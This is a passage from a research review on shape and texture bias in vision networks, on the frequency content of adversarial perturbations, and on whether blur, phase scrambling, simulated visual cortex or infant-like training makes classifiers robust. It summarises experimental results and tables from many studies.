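- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours, with more weight on those of similar colour. This smooths faint variation but preserves strong edges.
- **Colour:** turn the picture grey.

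Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second and chose a word from a list. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
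| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weakened and almost three quarters when the small squares were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, not texture, which fits the earlier results with scrambled silhouettes and BagNets. The same ResNet-50 can follow texture when cues conflict and still do fairly well when texture is weakened, because the conflict test measures which cue prevails when two disagree, while this test measures how well the network does when one cue is weak and the others still agree.

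However, the texture filter leaves a good deal of texture in place. After filtering, the share of the picture's energy in high frequencies, which Burgert and colleagues defined as those above 11 cycles per image, was still 49% of its original value. Stripes much wider than the filter's window of about 11 pixels would also survive. The 80% accuracy was therefore achieved with texture that was weakened but still present. Ordinary blur left only 31% of the high-frequency share but damaged contours more. No filter could remove all the high frequencies and keep the contours sharp.

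Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8 × 8 shuffle over pictures they had not shuffled. ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on these pictures and 6.9% on fully shuffled ones. The edges alone therefore accounted for much of the drop, though moving the squares accounted for more. The researchers also counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 50%. When they accepted the most probable answer instead, the figure for local shape rose from 27.6% to 36.1%, which is still less than half the human figure.

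Texture matters more when the categories are narrower. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with weakened texture and 24% with weakened local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of classes. Zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls were among the classes least affected by shuffling.

People can use global shape when little else is available, but they don't always need it. They lost only 3.5% of their accuracy when the large squares were shuffled, because a square 75 pixels wide can contain a dog's whole face. Scrambling impaired recognition far more in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, because silhouettes have no faces or other inner details.

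### Measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the conflict test with REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They made the shape pictures by outlining the object and its main parts in white on black, and the texture pictures by cutting patches from the object's interior and rearranging them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with agreement of 0.98 and 0.80 respectively.

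The test scores each picture by the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all its classes, rather than counting only first answers. A correct class scores 1 in first place, ½ in second and 1/100 in hundredth. The average over the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity, S, and the average over the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity, T. Its shape preference is S / (S + T). The sensitivities can therefore distinguish two networks with the same preference.

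ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, which is almost even, but 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. Adversarial training raised shape preference on the cue-conflict pictures but had no significant effect on REFINED-BIAS.

REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. It compares how well a network recognises clocks from outlines with how well it recognises strawberries from patches, so the result depends on the researchers' choice of categories. When they tried less distinctive categories, the effects of different training methods were no longer clear. Since the cues never appear together, the test can't show which one a network would use if the two conflicted. Kim and colleagues also judged the test partly by whether it confirmed their expectation that certain training methods increase the use of shape, which favours a test designed with that expectation in mind.

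Part of the original claim holds despite these criticisms. CNNs trained in the standard way of the 2010s relied more than people did on small regions of the picture, and they followed texture more often when it conflicted with shape. But the size of the difference in the cue-conflict test is unreliable, and the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that CNNs ignore shape or depend on texture above all. Their preference is better described as one for local patterns than for texture. This supports the frequency explanation only indirectly, because local patterns include fairly coarse ones as well as the finest detail.

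### Newer networks

Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate parts of an image, doesn't by itself remove the preference for texture. Hermann and colleagues replaced convolution throughout a ResNet-50 with local attention, which relates each position only to a small area around it. The resulting network had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. In the suppression test, an ordinary vision transformer scored almost the same as a ResNet-50 with modern training, so training can matter as much as architecture.

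Size and pretraining seem to help models balance shape and texture as people do. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that its very large transformer matched the human balance better than any earlier model. It used a human shape bias of about 0.96 for comparison, which is still the benchmark in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026).

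Among vision-language models, CLIP came closest to people in the suppression test, keeping 75.8% of its accuracy when local shape was weakened, compared with 76.3% for people. Kim and colleagues also tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open model of the same kind. On cue-conflict pictures, only one differed significantly from an even split between shape and texture, but on REFINED-BIAS all three significantly favoured shape. Three versions of DINOv2, which learns from pictures without text, favoured shape on both tests. None of these six models showed the strong texture bias of the older CNNs.

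Training with language may make image networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still mostly followed texture in a small cue-conflict test, while language-guided networks shifted markedly towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measures both accuracy and shape bias in models that answer in words, which helps to show whether a higher shape-bias score reflects better use of shape or merely less use of texture.

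Relying more on shape does not always help. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared an ordinary CNN with a version whose filters had gaps between their weights to cover wider areas. Only the last layer of each network was trained on the new tasks. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% and on silhouettes from 92.9% to 95.0%, but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. Many breeds have similar outlines, so telling them apart often depends on the coat.

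## Where adversarial perturbations lie in the frequency spectrum

The fourth premise of the frequency explanation is that adversarial perturbations work by changing fine detail. This could mean that standard attacks usually produce fine perturbations, or that a perturbation must be fine to be both small and effective. Only the second implies that a network would be safe if it stopped using fine detail.

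### Measuring a perturbation's spectrum

To measure a perturbation's spectrum, researchers subtract the original picture from the adversarial one, take the Fourier transform of the difference, record its strength at each frequency, and average the results over many pictures. Yin and colleagues did this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network attacked with projected gradient descent. The perturbations were about equally strong at every frequency, yet the paper describes them as concentrated in high frequencies relative to natural images.

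Both descriptions are correct, because the waves in a photograph get much weaker as frequency rises. Suppose a perturbation has equal power at every frequency, and a thousandth of the photograph's power at 7 cycles per image. Under the 1/f² rule, it has about a quarter of the photograph's power at 112 cycles, so it greatly changes the finest content while hardly affecting the coarse content. Most of its energy is also in fine waves, because there are more of them. In a picture 224 pixels wide, three quarters of all waves have more than 56 cycles in at least one direction.

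The attack method also affects the spectrum, because attacks with an l∞ budget usually keep only the sign of the gradient. This turns a smooth wave into sharp-edged stripes, adding finer waves. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) note this effect in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, but they found similar spectra with an l2 budget, for which the attack doesn't take signs, so the sign step is unlikely to be the main source of the fine detail.

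### Adding one wave at a time

A perturbation's spectrum shows what one attack changed, but the network may be just as vulnerable at other frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore mapped a network's sensitivity without using an attack:

1. Choose one wave and scale it to a fixed l2 norm, 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet.
2. Add it to each test picture, swapping its light and dark parts at random.
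3. Record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat for the other waves and plot the error rate against frequency.

These waves are large, with a root-mean-square change of at least 18/255 on CIFAR-10 and 10/255 on ImageNet. The ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some of these waves reduced accuracy to below 30%, although people could still recognise the objects.

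Adversarial training and training on pictures with random noise both made CIFAR-10 networks much less sensitive to fine waves, but slightly more sensitive to the coarsest ones. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures with common kinds of damage, averaging accuracy over five levels of severity. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect coarse waves.

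| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Training with noise fits the pattern well, because it greatly raised accuracy on noisy pictures and greatly lowered it on foggy and low-contrast ones. Adversarial training fits less well. It lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on low-contrast pictures, less than the 9 points it lost on unaltered ones, so only its 17-point loss on foggy pictures suggests a particular weakness to coarse changes.

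Frequency also did not predict the result of another experiment, in which the researchers trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This training lowered the network's accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it made the network less sensitive to individual coarse waves. The researchers suspect that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse detail, because coarse waves carry so much of a natural image.

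### One wave that fools a network on many pictures

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) explains why a single wave can be so disruptive. Convolution multiplies each wave by a fixed factor, so in a purely linear CNN that doesn't shrink the image, the wave with the largest overall factor changes the output more than any other perturbation of the same l2 size. This calculation treats opposite edges of the image as joined. If the network shrinks the image, the most disruptive perturbation combines the few waves that aliasing makes indistinguishable.

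Real CNNs are not linear, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the idea by adding the same wave to every picture. They chose the wave by trying many frequencies and counting how often the network changed its answer, which requires no access to its weights or gradients. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10/255, the best wave for each of four CNNs changed 51% to 82% of the answers, while random noise with the same limit changed 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, they used one wave for four CNNs, and it changed 35% to 50% of the answers at 10/255 and 62% to 76% at 20/255.

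The most effective waves for ImageNet networks had middle frequencies, and the networks were relatively robust to the finest ones. Perturbations from the fast gradient sign method were strongest around the frequencies to which each network was most sensitive, which were not always high. Fully connected networks mostly lacked these sensitivities, so convolution does seem to make networks sensitive to particular waves, though not necessarily fine ones.

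### Attacks confined to coarse waves

The most direct test of the stronger version of the premise is to prevent an attacker from using fine waves. Guo, Frank and Weinberger did this in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) using the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of cosine waves with whole and half numbers of cycles. They kept only the coarsest waves in the perturbation and used the gradient to find the smallest change that would fool an ordinary ImageNet network. The table converts their results to cycles per image and root-mean-square change.

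| Highest frequency allowed, in each direction | Numbers the attacker can adjust | Attacks that succeeded | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3/255 |
| 13.5 cycles | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1/255 |
| 6.5 cycles | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2/255 |
| 3 cycles | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2/255 |

Perturbations with at most 13.5 cycles in either direction fooled the network every time, and they only had to be about 1.6 times as large as perturbations without that limit. Guo and colleagues considered even the coarsest of these perturbations imperceptible, but they didn't test this with observers.

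Coarse waves also helped attackers who could see only the network's answers. One such attack starts from a heavily altered picture that the network misclassifies, then moves it towards the original in small random steps while keeping the answer wrong. Restricting these steps to coarse waves reduced the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. Random coarse changes were more likely to fool the network than random changes of the same size across the whole spectrum.

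Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks work well only because they have fewer possibilities to search. They compared four attacks, limited to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, and gave each the same number of frequencies to use. On ImageNet, the low-frequency attack was the most successful against both defended and undefended networks, so the choice of frequencies mattered as well as the size of the search.

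The low-frequency attack did worse than an unrestricted one against an undefended network. It usually did better against defended networks, which included an adversarially trained network and the four best entries in a 2017 defence competition. The defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one. Sharma and colleagues inferred that these defences had mainly protected against high-frequency perturbations.

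Sharma and colleagues counted a wide range of frequencies as "low". In most of their comparisons, the range included waves of up to 63.5 cycles in each direction in a picture 299 pixels wide. Their perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16/255, although people could still recognise the pictures. The coarse attacks by Guo and colleagues used a narrower range of frequencies and smaller changes, so they are stronger evidence against the premise.

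Coarse attacks succeeded less often than attacks using all frequencies against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Sharma and colleagues report a success rate of 54.6% with all frequencies, 46.4% with waves of up to 7.5 cycles and 26.5% with waves of up to 1.5 cycles. These figures probably include the 12.9% of pictures that the network misclassified without an attack, so the coarsest perturbations caused few new errors.

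### The dataset, the network and the attack

Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequency spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset and isn't inherently high or low. They attacked ResNet-18 networks and measured which frequencies in the perturbation most affected the output. These were mostly high for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low to middle for ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet. The pattern was similar with another CNN. It was also similar when the researchers shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, so image size alone doesn't explain it.

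Networks trained on different datasets also differ in how much they need coarse detail. The researchers removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, then tested the networks on unaltered images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

Some frequencies that Maiya and colleagues call low correspond to quite fine detail. They ranked 64 frequencies, following the 8 × 8 pixel blocks used in JPEG compression, and counted the first half as low. This half includes horizontal waves that repeat 84 times across an image 224 pixels wide. The finding that ImageNet perturbations are low to middle in frequency therefore doesn't mean that they consist of broad shading.

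The frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the network as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations moved towards low frequencies when the network relied more on low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* found that perturbations closely follow the attacked network's frequency sensitivity, which varies with its data, training and architecture. When the researchers trained a network to favour middle frequencies, the perturbations moved to those frequencies.

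An attacker can also choose the spectrum of a perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the internal code of an image generator instead of the pixels. Its perturbations are mostly low-frequency and fool networks of different architectures. Pixel-based attacks on the same networks produce perturbations with broader spectra.

### Blurring and JPEG compression as defences

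If a perturbation is mostly fine detail, blurring the picture before classification should remove much of it. JPEG compression has a similar effect, because it stores fine waves less precisely than coarse ones and often discards the faintest. Both methods can stop an attacker who doesn't expect them.

Early successes of this kind encouraged the belief that adversarial perturbations must be fine, but Maiya and colleagues object that the same test can't be used on coarse waves, because removing them would also remove most of what the network needs to recognise the object. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping parts of the spectrum between the original and adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 pictures, so that every test picture had a full spectrum. As they took more of the spectrum from the adversarial version, starting with the coarsest waves, accuracy fell gradually, so the attack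 wasn't confined to the finest waves.

An attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as the network's first layer. Blur multiplies each wave by a fixed factor and the gradient for that wave by the same factor, so an attack that follows the gradient favours waves that will survive. JPEG compression also rounds the strengths of the waves, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation.

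*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) similarly reports that, in earlier work, JPEG compression could work as a defence only if the attack did not account for it. Attackers may not need to know which filter is in use. When Guo and colleagues added JPEG compression to the network, their query-based attack made no progress with unrestricted noise. With coarse noise, it reduced the average change to about 8/255 after 30,000 queries, without using any information about the compression.

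Filtering can still make attacks harder. *DRIFT* (2026) tested JPEG compression against adversarial patches that disrupt robot-control models. At a quality setting of 50, compression reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. The rate rose to 28.7% when the attacker accounted for the compression, still much lower than without the defence. But a patch can change a small area heavily, so this result may not apply to faint perturbations across the whole picture.

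### Transformers and vision-language models

Recent studies of transformers have found adversarial perturbations in different frequency ranges. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Ortega Caro and colleagues, attacks on transformers used lower frequencies than attacks on CNNs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that perturbations for an ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet had less high-frequency content than those for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but more mid-frequency content than those for an adversarially trained transformer. The paper scaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so it compares their shapes, not the strength of the perturbations.

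The strongest recent evidence for the frequency explanation comes from a study of CLIP. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gradually removed higher frequencies from 1,000 ImageNet pictures and recorded how CLIP's internal representation changed. The representation changed smoothly for normal pictures and those with random noise, but abruptly for adversarial ones, even when the perturbation was only 1/255.

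The researchers also restricted attacks to particular frequency bands. Low-frequency attacks needed a strength of about 16/255, which left visible wavy patterns, to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. They report the same bias toward middle and high frequencies in other large vision-language models.

Nie and colleagues used this difference to build a defence. It compares CLIP's representations of an image and a smoothed copy, and if they differ, it adjusts the image to bring its representation closer to the copy's. Otherwise, it leaves the image unchanged. Across 16 image datasets, this improved on the best earlier defence by an average of 18.1% under a strong attack. Coarse perturbations would largely survive the smoothing, so the defence relies on coarse attacks needing to be large enough to be conspicuous.

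### Usually fine, but not necessarily

Adversarial perturbations for ordinary networks usually have much more of their energy at middle and high frequencies than photographs do. But low-frequency perturbations can also work. Guo and colleagues fooled an ordinary ImageNet network every time using only waves with at most 13.5 cycles across the image in each direction.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much fine detail contributes to the vulnerability. If the network were linear near each picture, the smallest l2 change that fools it would be inversely proportional to the length of the gradient over the waves the attacker may use. The mean squared change was 2.5 times as large when the attacker could use only coarse waves, so those waves would account for about 40% of the gradient's squared length, although they make up less than 2% of the waves. The finer waves would account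 for the other 60%, so an unrestricted attack would put most of its energy there, even though each coarse wave has more effect on average.

This is consistent with the results of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues, who found coarse waves more effective when they compared equal numbers of coarse and fine ones. But the 40% figure applies to only one network. CLIP appears to depend much more on finer waves, since coarse attacks on it needed about eight times the budget.

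Removing a network's sensitivity to fine detail would therefore make some attacks larger and easier to see, but small, coarse perturbations could still work.

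## Whether changing a network's cues makes it robust

If networks are vulnerable because they rely on fine detail or texture, training them to rely on something else should make them robust. Researchers have tried this by blurring pictures, disrupting chosen frequencies, imitating the brain and repainting the training images. Several of these changes helped against very small perturbations, but none was shown to match adversarial training at the usual perturbation sizes.

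Adversarial training is therefore the standard of comparison. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the best networks kept about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the usual budgets. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists 66.1% for a CIFAR-10 network from 2021 and 71.1% for one from 2023, under the same attack and budget. Many of the experiments below used budgets of 1/255 or less, so their percentages are higher than they would be at the budgets used in those rankings.

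The attack also has to be adapted to the defence. If the network blurs its input, the attack has to compute gradients through the blur, and if it adds random noise, the attack has to average gradients over many noise samples. A defence that changes only the training images doesn't require this, because a standard gradient attack already uses the gradients of the finished network, although a stronger attack may still lower the network's accuracy.

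### Why correlation cannot settle the matter

Trained networks that are less sensitive to fine detail could be more robust than others even if the lower sensitivity does nothing to protect them. This would happen if adversarial training made networks both more robust and less sensitive to fine detail. Differences in architecture can produce the same misleading correlation.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) removed the second problem by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. They attacked each network with projected gradient descent and measured its low-frequency bias, the share of its accuracy it kept when pictures contained only the lowest 10% to 40% of frequencies.

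Across all the networks, a stronger low-frequency bias was correlated with greater robustness. Among the adversarially trained ones, however, robustness rose with this bias and then fell. Robustness followed a similar curve as shape bias increased in that group, peaking at about 0.5, an even balance between shape and texture. Among the other networks, shape bias was correlated with better recognition of sketches and paintings but not with robustness. The most robust networks were all adversarially trained, so a correlation across the whole collection may reflect the training method rather than the cue.

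The network trained on stylised pictures had a higher shape bias than the ordinary one (0.81 compared with 0.21) but a lower low-frequency bias (0.56 compared with 0.63). An experiment that increases the use of shape therefore doesn't necessarily test the effect of using coarse detail.

Robustness could also cause the frequency preference. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that units in robust networks prefer frequencies closer to those that cells in monkey V1 prefer. Finding out which causes which requires changing the frequencies directly.

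### Blurring the input

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) began with two networks trained to imitate animal brains with methods from earlier studies. One was trained to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and to treat pictures as similar if mouse V1 responded to them similarly. The other was trained to classify small ImageNet pictures and to predict the responses of monkey V1. Li and colleagues attacked both networks with strong gradient-based methods and recorded the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong answer.

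Training a network to imitate the mouse brain raised the average size of that perturbation from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255. The perturbations also became coarser, with half of their power below about 10 cycles per image, compared with about 14 for the ordinary network. The mouse-trained network also classified hybrid images by the coarse picture more often.

The monkey-trained network fits the frequency explanation less well. The smallest successful perturbation grew by 37%, from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, but its spectrum hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 contains other robust features besides coarse ones. Mice see poorly, and cells in mouse V1 prefer about 2.7 cycles per image at the experiment's image size, compared with 16.3 for cells in monkey V1.

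Li and colleagues tested low frequencies directly by putting a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and training the network behind it. The blur had a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which halves the amplitude of a wave with 4 cycles across a 32-pixel picture and leaves 6% of the amplitude of a wave with 8. The network still classified about 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and Li and colleagues describe its robustness as comparable to that of more elaborate methods. They adapted the attack to the defence by computing the gradient through the blur.

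However, a fixed blur both changes what the network learns and weakens every fine perturbation before it reaches the network. The weakening could raise the size of the smallest successful perturbation even if the network's cues were no better. The protection is also limited, since blurring the input helped at 2/255 but not at 8/255 in the aliasing experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba.

On ImageNet, the link between robustness and low frequencies was weaker. More robust networks still tended to have coarser perturbations, but blurring explained less of how other robust networks handled damaged pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features in larger photographs may not be coarse. They also added the blur to a network already trained on sharp pictures, and it may still have relied on some of the features it learned from them.

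### Steering networks towards chosen frequencies

Shao and colleagues separated the two effects of blur by changing only the training pictures. They began with CNNs from an earlier project, each trained to name objects while matching activity in one of seven areas of the human visual cortex. Networks matched to later areas were more robust than those matched to V1. Matching a network to random signals, or to brain activity recorded for the wrong pictures, gave no such benefit.

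They attacked these networks with projected gradient descent at 4/255 and measured the share of each successful perturbation's power in each frequency band. They took a larger share to mean that the network relied more on that band. The table shows how this share correlated with robustness across the networks. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the networks by share and by robustness gives the same order.

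| Cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation was strongest for the band from 28 to 56 cycles, which the 2023 masking study had identified as the human channel. On this evidence alone, the networks seemed to become robust by learning to use the frequencies that people use.

Shao and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet categories, using a method called phase scrambling. A wave's phase is the position of its peaks. A single bright pixel in a dark row, for example, is a sum of waves whose peaks all coincide at that pixel. If each wave moves sideways by a random amount, their strengths stay the same but the bright pixel turns into noise. To steer a network towards a band, the researchers did the following:

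1. Split a training picture into waves and record the strength and phase φ of each.
2. Draw a random phase ρ for each wave.
3. Give the wave a new phase, the angle of M·e^(iφ) + (1 − M)·e^(iρ). The weight M is 1 where the original phase should survive, 0 where it should be random, and in between near the edges of the band.
4. Add the waves together again at their original strengths.
5. Use the result in place of the normal picture, with the same label, for 30% of the training pictures in a weak version and 50% in a strong one.

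Outside the chosen band, the scrambled picture contains as much energy as before but no useful information about the object. Filtering would remove those frequencies, but the network could still use them when they appeared in other pictures. When Shao and colleagues tried filtering, it gave less precise control over which frequencies the networks used and did not make the networks more robust.

The researchers then attacked the trained networks with standard projected gradient descent at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. They did not change the test pictures or the architecture, so no extra layer could hide the gradient. They trained five networks for each condition but did not use AutoAttack.

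Steering networks towards 28 to 56 cycles made them less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. The spectra of the new perturbations confirmed that these networks had shifted towards the intended band. Steering networks towards low frequencies left robustness the same or improved it slightly. Networks steered towards both the human channel and frequencies below 3.5 cycles were also less robust than ordinary ones.

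The researchers also scrambled only the human channel, to test whether networks' robustness depends on it. This reduced robustness, but less than scrambling the waves below 3.5 cycles did. The 0.98 correlation therefore doesn't mean that using the human channel makes a network robust.

To test whether the small benefit from low frequencies could account for the robustness of the brain-matched networks, Shao and colleagues trained two more sets of networks with a recipe as close as possible to the original. Networks steered towards frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far as the brain-matched networks but were no more robust than any of them. Networks steered towards a wider low range shifted up to four times as far, but only equalled the robustness of the network matched to LO, an area that responds to objects, even though that network had barely shifted.

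Part of the original correlation may come from how the researchers measured reliance. They inferred which frequencies a network relied on from successful attacks, so their measure also reflects vulnerability. Steering a network towards a narrow band of frequencies may make it respond more strongly to small changes in that band, which would help an attacker.

The experiment also used the 2023 estimate of the human channel. The 2026 reanalysis of the same people's answers puts the most important frequency near 14 cycles per image, and nobody has steered a network towards a band centred there. The correlations give little reason to expect that this would help, since networks that relied less on 7 to 14 cycles per image were more robust.

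### A geometric alternative

Shao and colleagues propose that robustness depends on how a network arranges its responses, not on which frequencies it uses. A network's response to a picture is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. As a dog in the picture turns, moves or comes closer, the point traces out a surface called an object manifold. If the surfaces for different objects are compact and well separated, a small change to a picture is less likely to move its point from one surface to another.

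On this account, a network's frequency preferences are a by-product of its stable responses. A network that responds to a dog in the same way from every angle will rely on features that change little as the dog moves, many of which are coarse. It will make little use of fine texture that varies unpredictably. Forcing a network to use low frequencies would give it a similar preference without making its responses stable.

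Two findings support this. Earlier work on the brain-matched networks found that their object manifolds, the sets of responses to different images of the same object, were more compact and easier to separate. It also found that giving networks only the coarse geometry of human brain responses reproduced the pattern of gains in robustness. In the new experiments, Shao and colleagues compared the distances between responses to 1,000 pictures in each network with the corresponding distances in one person's brain. Most of the steered networks were barely more similar to the brain than ordinary networks were.

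But the evidence against the frequency explanation is stronger than the evidence for the geometric one, because Shao and colleagues did not vary the arrangement of responses independently of everything else. They also acknowledge that individual brain cells have frequency preferences, which may need to be built into a network rather than learned from training pictures.

### A simulated visual cortex

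In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) found that CNNs whose responses better predicted those of monkey primary visual cortex (V1) were also more robust, with a correlation of 0.85 across 30 networks. They then replaced the first layers of a CNN with a fixed model of V1. The model applies small striped filters, whose sizes and frequencies follow measurements from monkeys, and adds random noise to each response, as real cells do. The remaining layers learn in the usual way.

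The researchers adapted projected gradient descent to this defence. The attack followed the gradient through the simulated cortex and averaged ten noisy gradients at every step. The table gives ImageNet results for ResNet-50, averaged over attacks with three different norms.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| Stylised pictures and adversarial noise in training | 74.1% | 17.3% |
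| Simulated V1 | 71.7% | 51.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% |

In tests with l∞ budgets of only 1/1020 and 1/255, the simulated cortex seems to match adversarial training while losing much less ordinary accuracy. The smaller budget is a quarter of a brightness step, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase the change. At such budgets, the score depends heavily on how well a network classifies unaltered pictures. Under attack, the adversarially trained network kept 84% of its ordinary accuracy and the simulated cortex kept 71%. With larger budgets, the accuracy of the simulated cortex fell to zero.

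Most of the benefit depended on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 percentage points, to about 4 points above the ordinary network. The noise did more than confuse the attacker, because a network trained with noise but attacked and tested without it kept over half of the gain. Adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 helped much less than combining noise with the V1 filters.

Tests that removed filters from a network give little support to the frequency explanation. When Dapello and colleagues removed the filters tuned to fine detail (above about 16 cycles per image for the picture size they assumed), accuracy under attack fell by 3.8 percentage points. It should have risen if fine detail were the weakness. Removing the coarse filters lowered it by 1.6 points. Some of the 3.8-point loss probably reflects poorer recognition in general, since accuracy on unaltered pictures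 fell by 4.7 points.

### Training that imitates an infant's sight

Newborn babies see blurred, low-contrast and almost colourless images, and their sight improves over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, asked whether networks would benefit from a similar start. They trained CNNs and transformers for 300 passes through the data, each representing one to four months of human development. Three properties of the pictures changed over time:

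- **Acuity:** a blur that became weaker with age.
- **Contrast sensitivity:** a threshold below which the researchers deleted a picture's weaker waves. The threshold fell with age.
- **Colour:** a gradual change from grey to full colour.

All test pictures were normal. The defence raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under projected gradient descent from 11% with ordinary training to 39%. The researchers didn't need to adapt the attack, because the defence added nothing to the finished network. But the largest perturbation budget was 0.001, again about a quarter of a brightness step. Lu and colleagues also report better results under "black-box attacks", but these consisted of random noise, which is much easier to withstand than a perturbation chosen to cause errors.

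The contrast threshold increased shape bias more than blur did. Training with the threshold alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone, 0.34 for ordinary training and 0.85 for all three changes together. The threshold was also the main source of robustness, although the researchers trained only one network for each of these comparisons.

The threshold deletes weak waves at any frequency. In photographs, most weak waves are fine, so it removes much of the fine detail, but it keeps the stronger fine waves that form sharp contours. This may explain why it works better than blur. A small perturbation can overwrite a faint pattern, coarse or fine, but not a strong one. If this explanation is right, a network is vulnerable to the extent that it depends on faint patterns, and fine detail matters mainly because much of it is faint.

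Blur may also have little lasting effect if it stops during training. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, a network trained first on blurred pictures and then on progressively sharper ones was no better at recognising the most blurred pictures than a network trained only on sharp ones. Continuing to show the network blurred pictures helps, but it adds cues more than it replaces them. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that a network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp pictures could recognise objects over a wider range of spatial frequencies.

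### Training networks to use shape

Training on stylised pictures greatly increases a CNN's shape bias but gives it almost no protection against gradient attacks. In Dapello and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on stylised pictures and specially chosen noise scored 17.3% under attack and the ordinary one scored 16.4%, even though no l∞ perturbation exceeded 1/255. The stylised network that Gavrikov and Keuper tested had a shape bias of 0.81, but it was not among their most robust either.

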